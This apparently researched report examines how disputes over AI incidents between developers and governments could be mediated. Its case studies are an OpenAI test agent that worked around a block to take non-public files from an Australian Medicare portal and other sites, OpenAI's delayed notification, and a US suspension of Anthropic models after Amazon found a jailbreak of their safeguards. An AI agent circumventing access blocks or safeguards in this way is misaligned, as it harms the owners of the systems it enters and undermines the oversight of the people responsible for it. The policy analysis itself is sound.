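# Mediating AI incidents between developers and states

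## What is an AI incident between a developer and a state, and what does mediation mean?

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to the agency in charge of the portal on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach later that month.

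An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes harm, unauthorised access or a serious near miss. The system in the Australian case was an agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, often without a person approving each step. The developer is the company that trains the model behind such a system and controls its records. The home state is the state where the developer is based and whose law chiefly governs it. An affected state is any state whose systems, people or interests the incident touches.

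Mediation means talks led by a third party who may propose terms but cannot impose them. It requires a dispute, and not every incident leads to one. A developer may report a break-in at once, hand over its logs and pay for repairs, and the government may be satisfied. The chapter on mediation in *International and EU Perspective* defines a dispute as "a disagreement over a point of law or fact" or a conflict of interests between two persons. It takes this definition from the Mavrommatis case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided in 1924. By this definition, a government and a developer have a dispute as soon as they disagree about what an agent took, when the developer should have notified the government, or what the developer owes.

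### The roles of states

Australia was a victim of the Medicare breach. *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of the country's "extreme concern". A victim state mostly needs information, which the developer has. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk interviewed by the International Bar Association for *Artificial intelligence*, describes "an imbalance of power" because governments lack the expertise and the insight into the models that they would need to hold developers to account.

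A state can also be a regulator, with the power to restrict a model or punish its developer. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of those models, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

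A government that buys AI depends on systems it did not build. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, objects in a declaration described by Biometric Update that countries without large AI laboratories are putting AI into public services and critical infrastructure with no say over how developers build or release it. A dispute between a government customer and a developer starts from their contract, which may favour the seller. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, cites one large provider whose updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A ministry that had signed such terms would enter any talks from a weak position.

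Only the home state can compel the developer to open its records or forbid it to share them. The United States and China are home to most developers of the most capable models, so nearly every other country would be dealing with a foreign company. A state can also have more than one role. Dickinson Wright mentions reports that AI agents tried to hack the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which would make the United States a victim of companies that it also regulates and whose interests it defends abroad.

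For this reason, a single incident can put two states and a company in dispute. Suppose a developer in state B tests an agent, and the agent breaks into a server of state A's health ministry and copies 200 files. The developer admits the break-in but says the files held no patient records. The ministry doubts this. It wants the complete logs, payment for repairs, and a promise of warning within a day if anything similar happens again. State B then forbids the developer to release the logs because they show how the agent found the flaw. State A is now in dispute with the developer about the files and with state B about the logs. If the developer would rather hand over the logs, it is also in dispute with its own government. An agreement between only the ministry and the developer would fail because state B controls whether the logs can be released.

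### Four kinds of dispute

Disputes between developers and states differ in what sets them off:

- unauthorised access by an agent, as in the Medicare breach;
- government restriction of a model, as in the directive that led to Anthropic's 18-day shutdown;
- harmful output, for instance when a chatbot produces sexual images of real people in a country whose law forbids them;
- disagreement over government use, for instance when a developer refuses to let an army apply its model to the choice of targets.

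The kind of dispute affects who holds the evidence, and so what a third party would have to obtain. The developer has the logs after a break-in. When the government imposes a restriction, it holds the reasons, and Biometric Update notes that the US directive left open what evidence it was based on and how anyone could review it. Harmful output is often public from the start, so confidential talks have less to protect. A dispute over military use may depend on plans that the government cannot show to the developer.

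### Ways of settling a dispute

Lawyers usually start from Article 33 of the UN Charter, which obliges the parties to a dispute that could endanger international peace to seek a solution by negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, regional bodies or other peaceful means of their choice. Few AI incidents so far would meet that threshold, though Article 2 commits member states more generally to settling their international disputes peacefully. Article 33 does not mention good offices, but the UN General Assembly put it on an equal footing with the other methods in its 1982 Manila Declaration.

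The United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) gives the fullest plain account of these methods. In good offices, a third party brings the sides into contact and carries messages between them. In mediation, the third party also proposes terms. The two are hard to separate in practice, and the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, the first general treaties on settling disputes between states, treated them as interchangeable. In 1962, for example, a go-between in the dispute over West New Guinea set out to help the sides draft an agenda in secret, informal talks, but came to think he would have to work out the agreement itself there.

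Fact-finding, which the Charter calls enquiry, establishes what happened. Under the 1907 Hague Convention, the investigators' report is limited to the facts, and the parties are free to decide what to do about them. The convention recommends the method only for disputes that touch "neither honour nor essential interests", which might seem to rule out a break-in at a health ministry. But states have also used inquiries for disputes outside that limit, as Britain and Russia did after Russian warships fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in 1904.

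Conciliation combines fact-finding with mediation. A commission, usually of three or five members, investigates the dispute and recommends terms in a formal report. The parties may normally refuse these terms, although the states of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States agreed in 1981 to treat such recommendations as binding. Arbitration and adjudication both end in a binding decision. In arbitration the parties choose the judges, while in adjudication (the Charter's "judicial settlement") they go before an existing court.

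If both sides could use each procedure, the methods would apply to the invented break-in at the health ministry as follows.

| Procedure | What the third party does | What binds the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Good offices | A diplomat from a third country gets the developer's security chief and the ministry's officials into one room and leaves the talking to them | Only what they agree |
| Mediation | A mediator hears each side alone, then proposes that an outside expert read the logs, that the developer pay for repairs and that it warn the ministry within a day next time | Only what they agree |
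| Fact-finding | Investigators read the logs, examine the server and report whether the 200 files held patient records | Usually nothing; who owes what stays open |
| Conciliation | A commission investigates the files and recommends terms in a written report | Usually nothing until both accept the terms |
| Arbitration | Arbitrators rule on whether the developer owes the cost of repairs | The award |
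| Adjudication | A standing court rules on the same claim | The judgment |

The parties can combine these. In the example, the dispute about patient records is a question of fact, and it would help a mediator without technical staff to have investigators answer it first. The promise of earlier warning, by contrast, concerns future conduct, and the sides can write it into an agreement even if no existing law entitles the ministry to it.

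Mediation requires each party's consent, both to the procedure and to the mediator. Under the Hague Conventions, the mediator's work ends as soon as one party declares that it rejects the mediator's proposals. Some treaties also set a time limit. For example, the American Treaty on Pacific Settlement of 1948, known as the Pact of Bogotá, sends the parties to another procedure if five months of mediation bring no solution.

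### What makes mediation quiet

Mediation is quiet when the parties keep its existence or its content from the public, at least until it ends. The United Nations names informality and confidentiality as the primary requirements of mediation, so some quiet is normal, but the degree varies. Chile and Argentina signed an agreement in 1979 accepting Cardinal Antonio Samoré as mediator in the Beagle Channel dispute, and his role was public, whereas the West New Guinea talks began in secret.

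Mediators who work privately on a delicate situation can be criticised by the public for inaction. A UN Secretary-General quoted in the handbook recalled a predecessor making this complaint about the office. Silence also makes the method harder to judge, because parties and mediators often decline, even afterwards, to record more than generalities. The public record of quiet mediation is therefore thin, and there is no reason to suppose that the cases in it are typical.

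Incident reporting and mediation can both be confidential, but they have different purposes. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, whose paper Biometric Update summarises, wants developers to notify a regulator in confidence when a model has serious cyber capabilities. Such a notice passes information one way, to a recipient set by a law or a promise, and does not require a disagreement. Mediation starts from a disagreement, and both sides discuss what happened and what should follow.

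Regulation sets general rules and penalties that don't require the developer's consent, while a mediated agreement covers one case and binds those who signed it. Regulation can provide the fallback if mediation fails, such as a fine, a lawsuit or publication. It can also give a government leverage, meaning something to offer or withhold to make agreement more attractive than refusal.

### Companies beside states

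Procedures for settling disputes between states do not normally admit companies as parties. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice or bring a dispute to the UN Security Council under Chapter VI. The General Assembly originally confined the 1992 handbook to disputes between states. A consultative group of diplomats later had the handbook's scope widened to include disputes with other "subjects of law", but its discussion of arbitration still covers only states and international organisations.

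States have long worked around this by taking up private disputes as their own. In the Mavrommatis case, Greece sued Britain over concessions that a Greek businessman held in Palestine. The Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada concerned fumes that drifted across the border from a privately owned smelter. In an AI incident, the affected state would likewise bring its claim against the developer's home state. Because states are not automatically responsible for what private companies do, the affected state would have to show that the home state had failed in some duty of its own. The developer, which has the logs, would not be a party to the case.

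Some treaties let companies bring claims. The United Nations mentions the mixed tribunals set up after the First World War and the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal of 1981, which heard claims from nationals as well as states. Investment treaties are the more common route today. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) describes one such arbitration, in which the Chinese owner of a Dutch chipmaker is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands after the Dutch government intervened in the company on national security grounds. Under these treaties, an investor normally brings a claim against the state where it invested. A developer might conceivably bring one against a government that had banned its model, but a government whose server had been breached could hardly bring one against the developer.

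Domestic law also leaves a gap. An Australian court can apply Australian law to a break-in on an Australian server, but the developer's staff, records and money may all be in California, where an Australian order for the logs has little force unless an American court helps. A regulator can fine a local subsidiary or block a service, but this may hurt the country's own users and still not produce the logs. Suing in the developer's home courts would require the affected state to argue in public, under foreign law, about weaknesses in its own systems.

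Mediation avoids part of this difficulty because it does not require both sides to be states. The mediator can be a state, an international organisation or a prominent individual. A ministry and a company can sign an agreement to mediate as they would any other contract. Getting the home state to join them would be harder, since it would have to accept a private company as its equal in the talks.

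### Liability for autonomous agents

The outcome each side can expect from mediation depends partly on what it could win or lose in court, and the law here is unsettled. Most of the recent analysis concerns the United States, where the largest developers outside China are based.

Lawyers broadly agree that the agent itself will not be the defendant. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will look for the person or company that authorised the conduct. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a US federal appeals court has similarly said that an AI agent cannot violate the hacking law, but the person using it might. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a theory from the law professor Daniel Gervais and the researcher John Nay. They argue that courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and could attribute an agent's conduct to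 its developer or user in the same way, weighing factors such as how far the agent persisted past obstacles. No court has yet adopted their factors as a test.

Civil claims look more promising than criminal ones. Speakers at a Washington panel thought that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law could all apply to a company whose agent did damage, and they warned against inferring criminal intent from an agent's acts (Keith 2026, *Panel*). Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, attributes the difficulty to hacking law's assumption that a human intended the break-in. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a recklessness provision in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might still cover a company that switched off a model's safeguards and left it a path to the internet. But in that provision only the damage can be reckless. The access must be intentional,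 so the question of whose intention counts remains.

Since January 2026, California's statute AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, observes that this works well enough for one agent from one company but poorly when agents from three companies hand tasks to each other, because the statute does not settle which company has lost the defence.

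Other writers consider the existing law inadequate, including Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, and Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. Rossini finds the gaps widest for model developers. In October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would expose both the builders and the operators of agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack something. Until a legislature or a higher court settles the matter, neither a government that threatens to sue nor a developer that defies the threat can be sure of winning.

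## What happened between OpenAI and Australia after the Medicare portal breach?

The public record of the Medicare breach is unusually full. On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age used them to reconstruct, sometimes to the minute, who learned of the breach and when. The reporting on the case mentions no mediator, and OpenAI and the government dealt with each other directly. The only way to judge what a mediator could have changed is to search the events for points where a third party could have acted.

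### From the breach to the announcement

Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States, the date some reports give), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test was blocked on the portal and worked around the block to reach non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal was an old, standalone system that researchers used for aggregate statistics. In a statement quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

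Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for almost two months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI began to review billions of past test and training runs. Its security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, or by 11 August according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. OpenAI waited four weeks before telling the Australian government. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

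During those weeks Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an AI-assisted digest of other outlets' reports, puts the meeting in early September, a week before the government received formal notice. OpenAI's security staff had known about the breach for about three weeks by then. It is not clear whether Altman knew about it or mentioned it to Marles.

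At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address where the public can report security flaws. The email described the flaw and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency's cybersecurity team did not find it until 2.12 pm on Friday, 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox. On Monday the team began testing whether the flaw was real, and on Tuesday, 15 September, it confirmed that it was. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, learned of the flaw the same day, according to 24 Ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*.

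The Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to assess advanced models, was among the last to hear of the breach. It learned nine days after the email, as did the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. They had some reason to worry, since ITPro reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehaving agents in the week before the news broke. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach first, speaking to reporters in New York during the UN General Assembly on 24 September, Australian time.

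Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complained about OpenAI's delay. In a Reuters report carried in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also promised that investigators would ask why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. He had already complained to Altman, who conceded that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to a BBC report relayed in Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

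The government's first account of the agents' activity on other websites was milder than later accounts. Albanese said OpenAI's agents might also have visited the websites of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles said those visits appeared "entirely normal". But according to the timeline drawn from the tabled documents, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. By early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

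### What the two sides wanted

The government complained more about how OpenAI notified it than about the damage. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", while Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox. Ministers needed to know what the agent had done in their systems, and their staff wanted the government to control when the public heard about it. The government also had a reason not to drive OpenAI away. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the government as keen for American AI companies to invest in research and development in Australia.

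OpenAI wanted to understand the breach before it spoke to anyone, and after the announcement it wanted to regain Australians' trust. AI companies hope to build data centres and research laboratories in the country, but the public was wary of them before the news. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity.

These positions were close. OpenAI admitted that the agent had done things it should not have and that the notice came too late. The government agreed that the agent had probably taken no personal details. None of the reports mentions a demand for money. That left open whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and what it would have to do the next time.

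### The hearing of 6 October

OpenAI published an apology on 29 September. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again in Sydney before the joint select committee on AI, a parliamentary inquiry. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon gave the press a short statement without taking questions, but the committee questioned him in public.

He said OpenAI gave late notice because it wanted more facts before telling those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He said the company had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties of breaches immediately and update them regularly. He said the company would also search its tests back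 to November 2025 for other incidents and monitor new models more closely during training.

Kwon cited a warning to the state government of New South Wales as evidence of the change. According to Infobae, he said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in an unforeseen way. He said this had enabled the company to tell the state about another improper access within 48 hours. The state's premier, Chris Minns, had said that an OpenAI agent got into a research database at the crime statistics bureau, though Infobae does not state outright that this was the same case. In the Medicare case, OpenAI gave notice 83 days after the access and 29 days after its staff had documented it. The New South Wales warning was far quicker, but it is a single case and the account comes from the company.

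Anthropic also gave evidence. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said it had searched for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none, and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". Both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, they acknowledged that notification was for now at their own discretion.

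On that account, OpenAI did not have to tell Australia anything. The law of its home state may not have required a report either, since LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that existing US state laws required one even for the Hugging Face attack.

### The police and the rapid review

Soon after the announcement, Marles said the breach raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, and Albanese said a taskforce would consider referring the matter to the police. The Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry, in answer to a written question, that no criminal investigation had begun because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics, which reports this answer, also asserts that the agent broke no current law, a claim the police did not make. An Associated Press report relayed in Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد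 السلامة* (2026) describes the question of whether anyone broke the law as unresolved.

As the victim, the government was the obvious party to make a formal report. Without one, the police did not have to decide whether existing law covered a break-in that an AI agent carried out without being told to.

Meanwhile the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review of how the government handles such incidents. It worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia itself. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It kept the report and its findings to itself, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The blog quotes three of the recommendations:

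- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for agents that break into systems.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections for developers who disclose them. The model is Australia's existing Limited Use rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that companies share about cyber incidents.
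- Recommendation 8 asks departments to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both. The offence would apply to a company whose model engages in harmful conduct if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

Other recommendations apply to the government itself. Agencies are to get clearer instructions on when to escalate a cyber incident, and are to shut down or isolate systems that don't need to be on the internet. Services Australia has permanently shut down the breached portal and is moving its public data to a better protected site.

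Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator, which would draw on the AI Safety Institute for technical expertise and could fine companies. The government is considering requiring developers to secure their models during development and use, identify and manage serious risks, notify the government of incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks, and comply with updated standards as the technology changes. It has not said how large the fines would be or when they would start. Government sources would not confirm to reporters whether the government had consulted AI companies about the plan, which the cabinet agreed to on the morning of the announcement.

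Accepting the recommendations did not change the law. Recommendations 3 and 8 only commit the government to consider options, and it plans to introduce its AI bill in parliament in 2027. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty for the breach.

### Where a mediator could have acted

Ninety-seven days passed between the breach and Albanese's announcement, and the Australian government did not know about the breach for the first 83.

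| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody | Neither side detected the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI | OpenAI gave no notice |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, a growing number of Australian officials | The news moved slowly through the government |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | OpenAI and the prime minister's office | The government feared that OpenAI would publish first |

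A mediator could not have helped before August, because neither side had noticed the breach. OpenAI held records of it but had not yet examined them. Services Australia had not detected the agent. Two years earlier, auditors had rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). That audit did not examine this portal in particular, but it makes the agency's failure less surprising. Closer monitoring by either side might have caught the breach in June.

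The 29 days of silence are a harder case. A company that is unsure what its agent did and which official to tell might call a discreet intermediary sooner than a foreign government. The intermediary could have urged OpenAI to send a partial notice at once, and could have put the company's security staff in touch with the Signals Directorate. This would have been good offices rather than mediation, since there was not yet any disagreement to mediate.

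It is doubtful that OpenAI would have called an intermediary. The company already had access to the government, since its chief executive met the deputy prime minister during those weeks. It also said it was waiting because it was still checking the facts, and that reason would have applied equally to calling an intermediary. A legal duty to notify by a deadline, or a notification agreement made before June, would have left OpenAI less room to wait. A mediator could have helped negotiate such an agreement if either side had seen the need for one.

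After 10 September, the delay was mostly inside the government. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, a weekend followed, and news of the confirmed flaw took four days to get from the Signals Directorate to the prime minister's office. OpenAI contributed to the delay by writing to a general mailbox. Either a well-connected intermediary or an emergency telephone number for AI developers could have got the message to the right desk within an hour. No outside mediator could have sped up the reporting between Australian agencies.

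Mediation was best suited to the last five days, when both sides knew the main facts, had things to trade, and could each embarrass the other by speaking first. A mediator could have proposed a date for both sides to publish, an agreed list of the websites the agents had visited, and a written promise from OpenAI to give notice within a fixed time in future. With the agreed list, Marles might have avoided describing the visits as normal when they included a failed attempt to obtain non-public data.

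But Albanese and Altman were in direct contact and could have agreed on all of this themselves. A mediator would have been worth the trouble if they had stopped speaking or no longer believed each other, and there is no sign of either in the reports.

An outsider could have been more useful in establishing the facts once the breach was public. The assurance that the agent took no patient records rests on OpenAI's review and a government investigation whose findings remain unpublished. Services Australia also helped to review the incident, even though its handling of OpenAI's email was in question. That email had described the agent's actions in more detail than the company's statement quoted in the press two weeks later. An independent investigator with access to OpenAI's logs and the agency's server could have given a more credible account. Such fact-finding would reassure the public only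 if the report were published.

A mediator could not have settled the legal questions, because only a court could decide whether the access was a crime, and only parliament could impose a reporting duty on every developer. But a mediator could have helped turn OpenAI's promise of prompt notice into a signed commitment, with a deadline and an agreed consequence for missing it. Kwon made the promise at the hearing without any such terms. OpenAI might have asked the government in return not to go to the police, and many Australians would have objected to such a secret bargain. In the end, nobody made a formal report, and nothing in the coverage suggests that the government got anything in exchange.

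The number of incidents also limits what mediation could do. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Most of these organisations probably needed a quick warning, the technical details and someone to answer questions. Using a mediator for each would have slowed down that help.

### Did publicity work better than quiet talks would have?

Before Albanese's announcement, Australia had received an email and the offer of a briefing. Within seven weeks of it, OpenAI had apologised and changed its notification practice, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed mandatory reporting before a parliamentary committee, and the government had promised a regulator. Private talks with OpenAI might have produced the apology and the new practice, but they could not have produced a rule for Anthropic or for developers that have not yet had an incident.

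Publicity also exposed the government's failings. Services Australia had missed the intrusion, and did not notice the email about it for a day and a half. Officials and OpenAI therefore both had something to gain from a confidential settlement. Under one, the public would not have learned that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, which came out because a senator asked for the documents.

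But Australia was going to regulate AI in some form even without the breach. Albanese (2026) addressed AI policy in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, more than two months before he disclosed the breach. That month he announced an Office of AI and a set of AI standards, according to The Medical Republic's *AI leadership late, but welcome, says healthcare expert*. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) reports that further plans followed on 21 July, including a legal duty of care. The breach more plausibly explains the specific attention to incident reporting and criminal liability.

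Australian pressure is also hard to separate from the other pressures on OpenAI. The company began its review of past incidents because of the Hugging Face attack, before the Australian government had heard of the Medicare breach. Știrile ProTV notes that OpenAI postponed a new model on safety grounds a few days after the Australian news, but the timing does not show that Australia was the reason.

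The outcry didn't visibly speed up the legislation either. Infobae reports that in September Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, wanted bills on AI safety standards in parliament before the end of the year. By November the government planned to introduce its bill in 2027.

Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and the disclosure brought the company a rebuke from the prime minister, a parliamentary hearing and the threat of new criminal offences. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about the next incident. The review evidently took this risk seriously, since its fourth recommendation is about protecting those who report, and HeadTopics says that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. But most of the anger was about the delay. A developer that told the right official within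 two days would probably be treated better than OpenAI was, and one that hid a breach and was found out would be treated much worse.

Quiet talks also need not have ruled out publicity. Neither side told the public anything from 10 to 24 September, and the government used part of that time to confirm and repair the flaw before Albanese announced it. A mediator could have worked within those two weeks without preventing the hearing or the review, as long as any agreement to stay silent had an end date.

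Australia's bargaining position was also unusually good. OpenAI and its rivals want Australian customers and sites for data centres, and they need the public's goodwill to get them, which is why a senior executive flew to Sydney to apologise. If the prime minister of a country where OpenAI has little business gave the same press conference, the company might offer a much less substantial response. That government would have more use for a third party that OpenAI felt obliged to answer.

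## How have other disputes between AI developers and governments been settled?

Australia had to persuade OpenAI, a foreign company, to cooperate. The US government has more power over American developers because it regulates them, buys from them and controls what they may export. In 2026 it used these powers against Anthropic twice. One dispute, over the safeguards on two new models, ended in an agreement after 18 days. The other, over the military's use of Claude, went to two courts, which issued opposing rulings, and was still unresolved in late November.

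### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend important systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government did not object.

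Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on 11 June during a call about something else with White House officials, who sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios, Amazon called officials that evening specifically to share its report, and at least five other companies also called.

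The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. The two accounts therefore differ on whether the government issued its order after failed negotiations or after hardly any.

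The order came at 5.21 pm in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required government approval before any foreign national could use the models, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern, and the government had given only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

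The dispute was mainly about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Officials said the technique unlocked dangerous capabilities. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

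Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. But Anthropic had given her the report, and the government had not agreed to accept her opinion. A fact-finder chosen by both sides might have had more influence.

The government may also have distrusted Anthropic for reasons other than the jailbreak, and better evidence about the jailbreak would not have removed that distrust. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. According to the *Post*, this damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the National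 Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

### How the two sides reached an agreement

Anthropic complied under protest and sent senior technical staff, who arrived in Washington on Sunday, 14 June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the weekend on the phone to officials. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current technology.

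By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are. This change of subject probably made an agreement easier, because Anthropic could not promise a model without jailbreaks but could fix a particular one and agree on how to judge the next. However, no public account of the talks explains what ended the impasse.

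Both sides had reasons to settle. The government could keep the models offline and threaten prosecution, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and its competitors were still selling their models. But Anthropic had technical skills that the administration valued, according to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who wrote that the matter "should be easily resolved". Anthropic could also have sued. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the export control letter was "on very shaky legal ground". But even a successful lawsuit could have taken months, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

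On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, about 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to a letter from Lutnick described in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, so the government did not need a court to enforce the deal.

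Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless coding requests. It promised government evaluators earlier access to important new models and to their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale has four criteria:

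- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The company reports that three less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested on this could do the same. If so, the suspension would have done very little to protect the public, because almost all of the same help was already available elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they support a claim it had been making since the first day.

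The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, checked the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had imposed the controls. That made it easier for the government to accept the result, but CAISI was not a neutral third party. Amazon was not neutral either, because it had invested in Anthropic and had made the complaint. It stepped back from the negotiations but later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

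None of the accounts mentions a mediator or any role for foreign governments in the talks, though their citizens also lost access. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described the US government's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch".

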